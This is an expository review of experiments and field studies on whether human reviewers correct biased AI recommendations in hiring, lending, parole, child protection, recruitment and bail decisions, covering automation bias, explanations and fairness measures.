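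Interviewees believed they could assess an individual case better than the AI. The experiment gives this belief little support, since the professionals' choices were no better than random picks. But the experiment also gave them little useful information. HR staff doubted that income was relevant to hiring, and bankers doubted that education was relevant to their own decisions. Participants thought the interview was the most important part, but they saw only a four-level score for it. They wanted a CV, family circumstances or some explanation of the grades.

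Participants also wanted to know how their decisions turned out. They received no feedback between choices on whether borrowers had repaid, and without it a person cannot learn when to trust the system. Several asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The researchers discussed the results with 14 specialists in AI, design and ethics, and later with eight policymakers from the Commission. The resulting proposals include asking reviewers to give reasons for overrides, checking those overrides for bias, and testing final decisions as well as the software for fairness. The last proposal follows from the experiment, because an audit of the fair AI alone would have missed German participants' bias against Italians. The researchers did not test whether the proposals work.

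### The American résumé experiment

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied racial bias in the screening of job applicants. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 1,526 screening decisions from the 528 who provided usable data. The participants were members of the public, although the trade publication HR Dive calls them "human recruiters". The largest group, 39%, reported a little experience in hiring or managing people.

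Each participant screened applicants for four jobs. For each job, they read a description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's assigned group. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers included him both to disguise the study's purpose and to check whether participants were paying attention. The résumés indicated race through names such as Gary O'Brien and roles such as treasurer of an Asian student union.

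A participant who avoided the unqualified man had to choose either two white applicants and one other, or one white applicant and two others. The researchers therefore measured the share of shortlists with a majority of white applicants.

The researchers wrote the résumés with ChatGPT and had other people rate them, so that they could pick four of similar quality for each job. They also simulated the AI's advice. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told the University of Washington that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns. A green tick marked each applicant the AI recommended and a red cross marked the rest. There were six conditions:

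- no advice;
- neutral advice, which recommended one white applicant and one other;
- moderate bias, set at the level the researchers had measured in three real language models;
- moderate bias of the same size against white applicants;
- severe bias in line with stereotypes, which recommended only white applicants for high-status jobs and only the others for low-status jobs;
- severe bias against stereotypes, with those recommendations reversed.

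The eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, paid at least $110,000 a year on average. The eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, paid about $30,000 to $35,000. The real models had favoured white names for both kinds of job. They ranked white names significantly higher in 92% of tests comparing white and Black names.

Every participant began with no advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order, with one job for each. They received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, regardless of their choices. In the instructions, the researchers said they wanted to compare AI tools with human decision-makers and see whether AI made hiring more efficient. The instructions did not mention bias.

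### How closely the Americans followed the AI

The table compares how often the AI favoured white applicants with how often participants put them in the majority. The AI's figures for moderate bias are averages across the three racial comparisons.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
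| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, in line with stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe, against stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received neutral AI advice or none. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they resisted a little but still followed it on roughly 85% to 91% of shortlists.

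The 90% figure is easy to misread, because even a shortlist with a white majority included one applicant from the other group. Converting it into a parity ratio shows the size of the disparity:

> White applicants chosen per shortlist: 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.90 out of 2, a rate of 0.95  
> Other applicants chosen per shortlist: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.10 out of 2, a rate of 0.55  
> Parity ratio: 0.55 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.58

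A participant who followed the AI every time would have produced a ratio of 0.50, the lowest the design allowed. The moderate bias is more worrying in practice because it came from real models. At a white majority of 75%, the ratio is 0.71, below the 0.80 that American regulators treat as a warning sign. Without AI, the ratio for the same high-status jobs was about 1.

Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington that people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". But participants had little chance to notice it, because each saw severe bias only once, as ticks beside two applicants of the same race. An unbiased AI that picked two of the four equal applicants at random would also choose two of the same race a third of the time. Following the advice was not unreasonable for any one participant, but it produced a large disparity across all of them.

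Participants who told the researchers that the advice was poor still moved towards it. When it was severely biased against white applicants for high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority than without advice. Among participants who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. People may guard against familiar prejudices and miss unfamiliar ones, although this analysis was exploratory and the idea needs a dedicated test.

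Wilson and colleagues point to a smaller experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people reviewed advice that favoured German or Turkish applicants. Participants relied less on the advice when they noticed that it was biased. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study did not rely less on advice after a written warning, so people may respond less to being told about a bias than to noticing it themselves.

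### A short test before screening

The experiment also tested whether taking an implicit association test could reduce bias. Some participants took the test before they screened résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. In the test, people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and their reaction times are used to measure how closely they associate two ideas, here race and social status. Some employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

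When participants took the test first, they chose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. For high-status jobs, they became more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants. In the comparison with Asian applicants, the main change was that participants preferred Asian men less for low-status jobs.

This result is promising for a five-minute exercise but not yet reliable. The order of the tasks changed the effect of job status overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect also did not depend on which advice participants saw, so the test may have made them think about stereotypes in general without helping them notice a biased AI. Their test scores did not predict their decisions. An employer who tried this would still need to check how it affects real shortlists and whether the effect lasts beyond half an hour.

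### Why the two studies disagree

The professionals followed even the strongest advice 55% of the time, while the Americans' shortlists matched severely biased advice about 90% of the time. The figures measure different things, but in both studies a result near 50% would mean the advice had almost no effect. The difference in measurement alone cannot explain a gap this large.

The most likely cause is that the candidates were equal in one experiment and different in the other. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the four qualified applicants equal, so participants had no strong reason to prefer anyone and the AI's tick could decide their choice. The European applicants differed in education, income, age and interview score, and the professionals had already said which of these they cared about. A participant who valued education had a reason to reject advice that favoured the less educated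 applicant. Such reasons also seem to have made the professionals overconfident. Their average confidence in their choices was 3.3 on a four-point scale, although the choices were no better than chance.

The workload may have added to this. A table of six traits takes seconds to compare, while the Americans had four minutes for five résumés and a job description, and following a tick is an easy way to finish when time is short.

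The advice also differed in form. The Americans saw a tick or a cross recommending a decision, while the European AI showed a grade for each trait, so participants could see where they disagreed with it. The Europeans were also told what their system took into account, whereas the Americans knew nothing about theirs. This information cannot explain the whole gap, because the professionals ignored the AI they had been told was fair as often as the one they had been told could discriminate.

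Professional experience might make people trust their own judgement more, but the studies cannot show whether it does. Each had only one kind of participant, and the studies also differed in country, task and type of bias.

The Europeans followed the AI's advice less than the Americans did, even though their pay gave them more reason to follow it. They earned more if they chose well, and following the AI was the better strategy, while the Americans earned the same whatever they did. However, less than a euro was at stake, and without feedback the Europeans could not discover that the AI was outperforming them.

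Neither team varied these features one at a time. A more informative experiment would give the same recruiters, using the same AI, some shortlists of equally qualified applicants and some of clearly unequal ones. If the explanation based on candidates is right, recruiters will follow biased recommendations most readily in close cases. Organisations also tend to send close cases to human reviewers, because the computer's answer is least certain there.

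### What accountable staff might do differently

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers assigned the advice at random, so they can attribute differences in choices to the advice. To isolate this effect, they also removed much of what surrounds a real decision, and it is hard to predict which way the missing parts would change the results.

Accountability is the clearest example, because no participant in either study had to explain a choice to a manager, a court or a rejected applicant. The prospect of an appeal might make a caseworker read the file more carefully. It might also make the caseworker follow the system, since nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with it. A German interviewee in the Joint Research Centre study said staff could depart from a system's loan assessment if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer. Sterz and colleagues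 warned that this kind of rule could discourage overrides.

Real files also contain evidence that laboratory files lack. A benefits official can compare a bank statement with a claim form or ask the claimant for another document, and may find that a flag is wrong. The American participants could not find such a mistake, because the four main applicants were equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified man. Both experiments tested whether people resist a biased preference, so they provide less evidence about whether people correct factual errors, which is what case-level review does best.

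Participants made only 12 choices in one study and four in the other, so neither study tested the effects of long use. A recruiter who uses the same software for a year might gradually notice that it rejects good applicants from one group, or might stop reading the résumés. In the American study, the researchers also removed every trial in which someone chose the unqualified applicant (345 of 2,300, or 15%), so the results reflect more attentive participants than the full sample did.

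Finally, both large studies concern the award of a benefit, a job or a loan. An official who reviews fraud flags decides whether to impose a burden, usually on one person at a time and with no rival applicant for comparison. The Dutch experiments come closest to that situation, and their result for civil servants, obtained after a scandal well known to Dutch officials, differed from the earlier result.

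## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers notice bias

The Americans in the résumé experiment saw only ticks and crosses, so they could not tell why the AI preferred one applicant to another. Many researchers and policymakers expect that explanations showing which features drove a result will let reviewers see the bias and correct it.

Explanations can help reviewers notice bias without leading them to correct it. A loan officer may notice that a system marks women down and still refuse a particular woman because the other reasons for refusing her look sound. Experimenters therefore have to measure both how fair participants think the system is and how they treat each group.

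Experiments have tested two main kinds of information given to reviewers. A feature-based explanation shows how much each feature pushed one person's result up or down. A disclosure describes the system as a whole, for example by stating that it recommends fewer women than men.

### Loan decisions with open and hidden bias

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest test of the two steps. The researchers asked 350 members of the American public to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applicants' profiles came from a lending website and listed details such as loan size and occupation. They did not include gender, which American lenders are not allowed to consider, so the researchers assigned it such that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They then trained models on this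 data.

Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which their model used directly. The others saw the applicant's college, which acted as a proxy for gender because several of the colleges were women's colleges. This proxy is realistic. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which the company dropped in 2018, downgraded graduates of women's colleges after learning from ten years of mostly male hiring data.

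Each participant judged ten applicants, received a disclosure and judged ten more. In each batch, the AI recommended three of the five men and two of the five women, a parity ratio of 0.67. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart for every applicant, with blue bars for features that pointed towards repayment and red bars for those that pointed towards late payment.

Everyone learned from the disclosure that the AI had failed the 80% rule. In the college version, some people also saw which colleges were linked to women. The rest instead read a general warning about proxies that used ZIP codes and race as its example.

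The table shows how each kind of information changed participants' five-point ratings of the AI's fairness and the parity ratio of their own decisions. A drop in the rating means participants noticed more unfairness. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Information added | Gender version: rating | Gender version: parity ratio | College version: rating | College version: parity ratio |
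|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosure, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Bias disclosure, explanations already shown | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Bias and college disclosure, no explanations | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Bias and college disclosure, explanations already shown | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and all disclosures, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

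### Why explanations made decisions less fair

When the AI openly used gender, explanations revealed it. Participants who saw them rated the AI as much less fair, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. But they also accepted women 13 percentage points less often than participants without explanations. In the college version, explanations did not help participants notice the bias, and those who saw them still accepted fewer women.

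Participants' written reasons suggest that the explanations failed because the charts gave people new grounds for agreeing with the AI. In the college version, people who saw a red bar beside a women's college wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". In the gender version, some participants set gender aside and then found that the remaining bars still pointed towards late payment. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing in which explanations also led to less fair decisions, even after participants had stopped seeing the AI's advice.

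The explanations raised accuracy by about four points in the gender version and two in the college version. But the researchers had built the gender difference into the repayment data, so a participant who copied the AI's bias would usually score better. A lender that judged the explanations only by accuracy might have counted them as a success, and an organisation could make the same mistake with real data that reflect past discrimination.

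*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) formally explains why proxies are hard to see. An explanation can leave out gender and still apply only to men. In the paper's example, a system rates a man as a good credit risk for reasons that never mention his gender, and a reviewer who reads only his file cannot tell that no woman in the data fits the same description.

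### What the disclosures added

Telling people about the bias without giving them explanations did not measurably change their decisions. A written warning also had little visible effect in the Joint Research Centre experiment.

Disclosures worked better for people who already had explanations. In the college version, the parity ratio rose by 0.10 after the general warning about proxies and by 0.16 when participants also learned which colleges were linked to women. But these gains mostly offset the drop in parity that the explanations had caused. The ratio for these participants differed by only 0.03 from that of people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures, a difference that chance could explain.

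Even this improvement is somewhat uncertain. Every participant received a disclosure between the two batches, so there was no comparison group to measure how much decisions would have changed through practice alone.

Some participants knew about the bias but did not know what to do about it. One recognised Bryn Mawr as a women's college but could not tell from the chart whether the prediction was discriminatory. Others forgot which colleges were which. A few trusted the system, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Reviewers can learn from a disclosure that the system refuses too many women, but not which women it should have accepted.

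### Overrides that moved the errors around

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022, final version 2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI made six errors, all in line with stereotype. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

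All participants received the same recommendations. A third saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as "husband" or "wife". Both kinds of explanation were truthful because the researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed.

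Participants who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. They also overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three groups, about the same as the AI's 57%.

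One measure of fairness nevertheless improved when explanations highlighted gendered words. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of female professors for teachers but only 22% of male professors, a gap of 19 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 10 points because participants mislabelled fewer women and more men, while highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

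With "professor" as the signal, the signal detection formulas used earlier give a sensitivity of about 0.5 for biographies of either sex, based on the averages for participants without explanations. These participants were equally poor at telling professors from teachers for both sexes, but their threshold was lower for men, meaning they needed less evidence to call a man a professor. Gendered highlighting seems to have moved the thresholds closer together without raising sensitivity.

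Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of the review. It is progress for an employer that wants equal error rates, but it does not help a male professor whom a participant now mislabels as a teacher, or fulfil an organisation's promise that reviewers would correct mistakes.

Explanations that revealed the use of gender led to less equal decisions in the loan experiment but more equal ones in the occupation experiment. One likely reason is that the loan charts showed gender beside several features that seemed legitimate, which gave people other grounds for agreeing with the AI. The gendered highlighting in the occupation experiment gave them few. Real systems usually mix suspicious and legitimate-looking features, so the loan result is probably the better guide to practice. People in the occupation experiment also trusted the same biased recommendations more when the highlighted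 words looked relevant, so a vendor could use such highlighting to mislead reviewers.

### Tests with people who work in hiring

Both experiments used members of the public, and later work gives little evidence that professionals would do better. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), 410 HR managers in Germany used a recruitment dashboard, either in a basic version or with one of three styles of explanation. Managers who knew more about AI had a poorer objective understanding of what they saw.

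In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested group-level information instead. They built a dashboard that compares how often a job-matching system suggests vacancies to different groups, and planted biases in the dashboard's data on 10,000 invented candidates. Thirty-five HR employees and 35 job seekers each chose a trait, such as age, and named the group that the system treated worst.

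Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and only four named the wrong group. Participants noticed bias much more often than people given feature-based explanations did for the college proxy, though the dashboard made the task easier by displaying a score for each group. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Only the time people spent on the task significantly predicted success.

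Participants often found the disadvantaged group without understanding the fairness measures. After using the dashboard, they had a median score of 43% on a test of understanding. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt more confident but scored barely higher. Verheyden and colleagues therefore recommend short comprehension checks before anyone relies on a reviewer's judgement. Participants did not decide individual cases, so the study cannot show whether noticing the pattern would have changed decisions.

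### A chart of the system's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed people group-level information while they made decisions. They recruited 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Participants read profiles of parole candidates, each with a photograph and a criminal record, and granted or denied parole.

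The profiles came from the data behind the COMPAS dispute. The researchers copied each criminal record across Black and white men and women, so that every group had the same rate of reoffending. Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order:

- 8 decisions without AI;
- 16 decisions with a recommendation to grant or deny parole;
- 32 decisions with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, which the researchers call a "fairness explanation".

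The loan charts showed how each feature affected one applicant's result, while the parole chart showed how each feature contributed to a gap between ethnic groups. On the parole chart, a dotted line marked the size and direction of the overall bias, horizontal bars showed each feature's share of it, and a pop-up note described the effect on people. A short video explained how to read the chart.

The gap concerned the AI's positive predictive value (PPV), which here means the share of people it expects to reoffend who really do. Daish and colleagues propose calculating a feature's contribution by shuffling its values among the candidates many times and measuring the gap again:

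> Gap: S = PPV for the majority group − PPV for the minority group  
> Contribution of a feature = S − average S after shuffling that feature

Suppose the AI's PPV is 70% for white candidates and 50% for Black candidates, a gap of 20 points. If shuffling the number of previous crimes reduces the average gap to 12 points, that feature contributes 8 points. A chart of these contributions could expose a proxy that an ordinary explanation would miss, because a neutral-looking feature that drove the gap would have a long bar.

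The experiment did not test whether the chart helps people correct biased recommendations, because the recommendations were not biased. The researchers used no real AI. They generated the bias figures at random and balanced the recommendations so that they were right half the time for every group. At most, the chart could make participants themselves more even-handed.

### Did the chart make decisions fairer?

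Daish and colleagues mainly measured absolute gaps, such as the difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. They report that seven of the ten gaps they tested differed significantly across the conditions, and that these gaps were smallest with the chart.

However, the number of decisions also changed, and absolute gaps shrink as people make more decisions. With 8 decisions, a participant judges four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake about either group creates a 25-point gap, compared with about 6 points with 32 decisions. The last column of the table shows the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time, roughly the accuracy in every condition.

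| Condition | Decisions | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| AI recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

Participants who were unbiased in every condition would therefore have produced almost the same decline. The researchers state that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. They could check by drawing eight decisions at random from each condition and comparing the gaps again.

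A second reported benefit has a similar problem. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates had reoffended and participants judged correctly about 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials without AI should have been correct. The 45% figure probably comes from averaging over participants who denied parole never, once or twice.

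The study is more informative about whether people can use such a chart. After watching the video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and rated the system as harder to use with the chart.

### What to show a reviewer

Feature-based explanations are useful for showing that a system directly uses a protected trait, but the experiments give no good reason to rely on them to reveal proxies or to expect them to make decisions fairer. Figures for whole groups and information about proxies are better at helping people notice a problem. Of these experiments, only the loan experiment provides good evidence that this information also affects decisions, and there it mainly offset the effect of the explanations.

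In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Law, Malik and colleagues gave 16 people two versions of a bias report. When the report listed only the measures the software had flagged, participants paid less attention to the rest, even though they could still open them and often considered them important.

A warning about the particular case could also help a reviewer. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents software that flags and explains hiring decisions that would have been different if the applicant had different protected traits. This would give reviewers a list of individual decisions to reconsider, which the loan participants lacked. The software may still miss proxies for those traits, and the paper leaves to future work whether the explanations change what reviewers do.

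All three decision experiments have the same limits as the hiring and lending experiments. Members of the public judged between 14 and 56 short profiles in one sitting, and their decisions affected no real applicants.

Goyal and colleagues see disclosure as an option when nobody can correct the model itself, for example because the organisation can access it only through a vendor's online interface.

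## Field trials and records from systems in use

Field studies follow social workers, recruiters, judges and admissions officers, whose decisions have real consequences, unlike those made in the laboratory. But researchers in the field can seldom make a system biased on purpose or let it decide alone, and they often have no record of what the right decision would have been. Field results are more encouraging than laboratory results in child protection and recruitment, but not in the courts.

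### A risk score for child protection teams

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which the economists Grimon and Mills (2026) describe in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*. When somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning. The team must decide unanimously whether to send an investigator to the family, and it sends one in about 30% of cases.

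During the trial, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some of the children. The score reflects the estimated probability that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. That probability is under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 earlier records of reported children. It relies mainly on the family's history with child protection and does not use race, ethnicity or disability. It also leaves out the new allegation, because the county does not upload the text of incoming reports to the servers that calculate the score.

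The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly decided whether teams could see each household's scores, and that decision held if the household was reported again. Teams did not have to look at the scores, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Because the assignment was random, the researchers can attribute later differences between the two groups of families to the scores, unless those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

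### Fewer injuries without following the score

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose teams had access to scores later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the scores had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

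A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment did meet that standard, falling by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them, and none of the six was significant by itself. Other methods gave similar, though sometimes weaker, results. The evidence that children benefited is therefore good but not conclusive.

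When teams had the scores, investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no scores. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards. The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by following the scores. They investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores.

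The teams' notes point to a possible explanation. When a score was available, teams more often discussed siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills infer that the score spared workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty about the child's situation.

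### The effect on Black children

When teams could not see the scores, they investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was widest, at 60 points, among children with below-median scores. When teams could see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Selective adherence, in which workers disregard reassuring scores for Black families, would have produced the opposite result. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score gave workers a better reference point than a stereotype.

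However, only 170 of the children were Black, less than 4% of the sample. Some of the groups in this comparison may have contained as few as 23 children, so a different decision about one child would have changed that group's rate by more than four percentage points. Across Black children at all levels of risk, access to the scores reduced investigations by an estimated 13 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise. The trial was also too small to show that the Black children whom teams no longer investigated were safe, although the researchers found no sign of additional harm.

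The estimated gaps in children's health by race, ethnicity, sex and family income, as measured by the harm index, also shrank by 50% to 80%, but chance could explain each change. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together. The researchers later found that a software command had calculated that test wrongly, and they no longer rely on it. The 2026 version is therefore the better one to cite on whether human review reduces disparities.

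### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

Every family in the trial had a human team, and only the team's access to the score varied, so the trial measures what a score adds to human judgement. Assessing human review as a safeguard requires measuring what people add to a score, by comparing the teams with an algorithm deciding alone.

The county could not lawfully run that comparison. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency and would get a low score. It also sets a standard for abuse and neglect, and allegations that fall short of it should not be investigated, however high the child's score.

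Grimon and Mills simulated the comparison instead. They took the families whose teams had no access to scores, ranked the children by score, and assumed that the county had investigated the top 30%. Under this rule, the county would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than the unaided teams did. Teams with access to scores had more equal investigation rates across race, ethnicity, sex and income than the simulated algorithm, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

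Simulating harm is harder. If a team left a child alone but the algorithm would have sent an investigator, nobody can observe how the child would have fared after a visit. The researchers therefore tried a range of possible benefits:

> Estimated harm = the larger of (observed harm − assumed benefit of an investigation) and the lowest possible harm

The researchers also favoured the algorithm by assuming that, if a team had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have left alone, skipping the visit would have done no harm. Even so, the teams with scores did slightly better than the simulated algorithm for any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, which the researchers consider the realistic range. This difference could also be due to chance.

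A more basic weakness of the simulation is that the algorithm is not given the caller's new allegation. The team hears it in full, which gives it a large advantage. An agency that wanted to automate these decisions would probably give its model the allegation too, which might change the result. Grimon and Mills consider the team's additional information one reason the arrangement worked, and they advise designers to preserve some informational advantage for the human decision-makers.

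Equal investigation rates are not necessarily fair. In cases handled without scores, Hispanic and low-income children had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, so there may have been good reason to investigate their families more often. The researchers found no evidence that the algorithm's additional investigations would have further reduced harm, but this finding depends on the same assumptions.

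How the county organised the work may also have helped. Workers had to persuade one another, and their training included examples in which following the score would have been wrong. Larger teams achieved more equal results on some measures, though the county did not assign team sizes at random. A caseworker who reviews flagged benefit claims alone, without such training, could respond to a score differently.

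### Earlier studies of child-welfare hotlines

Two older American studies also found that child-welfare workers improved on an algorithm. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, which reports their own experiment on college admissions.

In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the child's risk. This was true even when an override required a supervisor's approval. In a 2022 study of a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children was 9% with the workers' decisions, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone.

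Cheng's result and the Colorado trial, in which the score reduced a disparity that the workers had created, can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Workers can narrow the gap when an algorithm treats groups more unequally than they do, and a score can help workers narrow it when their own decisions are more unequal. An agency has to measure disparities in both the algorithm's scores and the workers' decisions before it knows which needs correcting.

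The two older studies did not randomly assign scores, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the trial. A narrower gap in investigations also does not show whether the workers were right about which children not to investigate.

### Danish recruiters who could search for themselves

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, can consider candidates their software did not recommend. For each vacancy, the software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can look through the list or skip it, then search the database by hand. On average, a recruiter contacts 23 people about a vacancy. Jobindex hides the candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

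Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed records of 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, where Kaya works. They calculated a parity ratio for each stage, comparing women in the database with men. When candidates had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from first names, a method that performed very well in tests.

| Candidates | Parity ratio, women to men |
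|---|---|
| AI's full list of 100 | 0.642 |
| AI's top candidates, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Contacted through manual search, AI's list skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted through manual search after using the AI's list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when the recruiter used both | 0.854 |

If Jobindex had automated the whole process, it would have contacted the AI's top candidates. For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, these candidates' ratio was 0.710. Recruiters raised it to 0.791 when they chose from the list, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. In the American résumé experiment, by contrast, reviewers mostly reproduced the AI's bias.

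Recruiters probably did not correct the balance deliberately, since they could not see which candidates were women, although a CV can contain hints. Kaya and Bogers note that the lists became more balanced as recruiters looked at candidates more closely. When recruiters skipped the AI's list, for example, the ratio was 0.687 among the candidates they viewed in search results and 0.813 among those they contacted. Perhaps some women looked more suitable to a careful reader than the software estimated. The developers trained the software on candidates' responses to earlier job suggestions, and the researchers suspect that it learned bias from a period when recruiters could see names and photographs.

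Hiding gender also makes selective adherence much harder, because a recruiter cannot easily treat the AI's advice about women differently from its advice about men. The result therefore gives little reassurance about caseworkers or border officers who can see a person's name and face.

### Did using both really work best?

Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining the AI's list with manual search is "more than the sum of its parts", because it produced the most balanced set of contacted candidates. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved the AI's list. Jobindex's log covers a very large number of real cases, but recruiters chose when to use the AI, often according to a vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The log therefore doesn't show what they would have done under a different arrangement.

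That choice could create the apparent benefit. The researchers compared the candidates with everyone in the database, not only with people qualified for the job. Men hold 81% of the CVs in the electrician category, so a recruiter hiring an electrician will contact mostly men with or without the AI. If recruiters often skipped the list for jobs like this, manual search would look less balanced than it is.

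The paper's averages suggest that something like this happened. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The skipped vacancies therefore seem to have leaned towards men by about 0.03 compared with the others before any recruiter acted. The full advantage of the combined process over manual search is only 0.04. Jobindex could settle this by showing the list for a random half of its vacancies.

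The averages also hide large differences between occupations. When the researchers compared contacted candidates only with others in the same job category, women were at a disadvantage in 85% of the 87 categories. In childcare, 64% of the CVs were from women, but their ratio was 0.73. In executive management, where 75% were from men, women had a ratio of 1.39. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in parity between vacancies, which the researchers attribute partly to the recruiters all using the same standard search tool.

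Candidates replied positively slightly more often when lists were more balanced, though the link was very weak. Jobindex does not know which candidates employers eventually hired, so it cannot tell whether employers' choices undid any improvement in balance.

### Kentucky judges and bail recommendations

American judges differed from one another much more than the Danish recruiters did. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail, a sum a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial, for anyone a scoring system rated as low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to these ratings, according to *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In the months before the change, 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those.

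This was a natural experiment, in which somebody other than the researcher changes the rules for some people but not for others. Defendants with scores from 0 to 13 now came with a recommendation, while those with scores from 14 to 24 did not. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed for the two groups:

> Effect of the recommendation = change for low- and moderate-risk defendants − change for high-risk defendants

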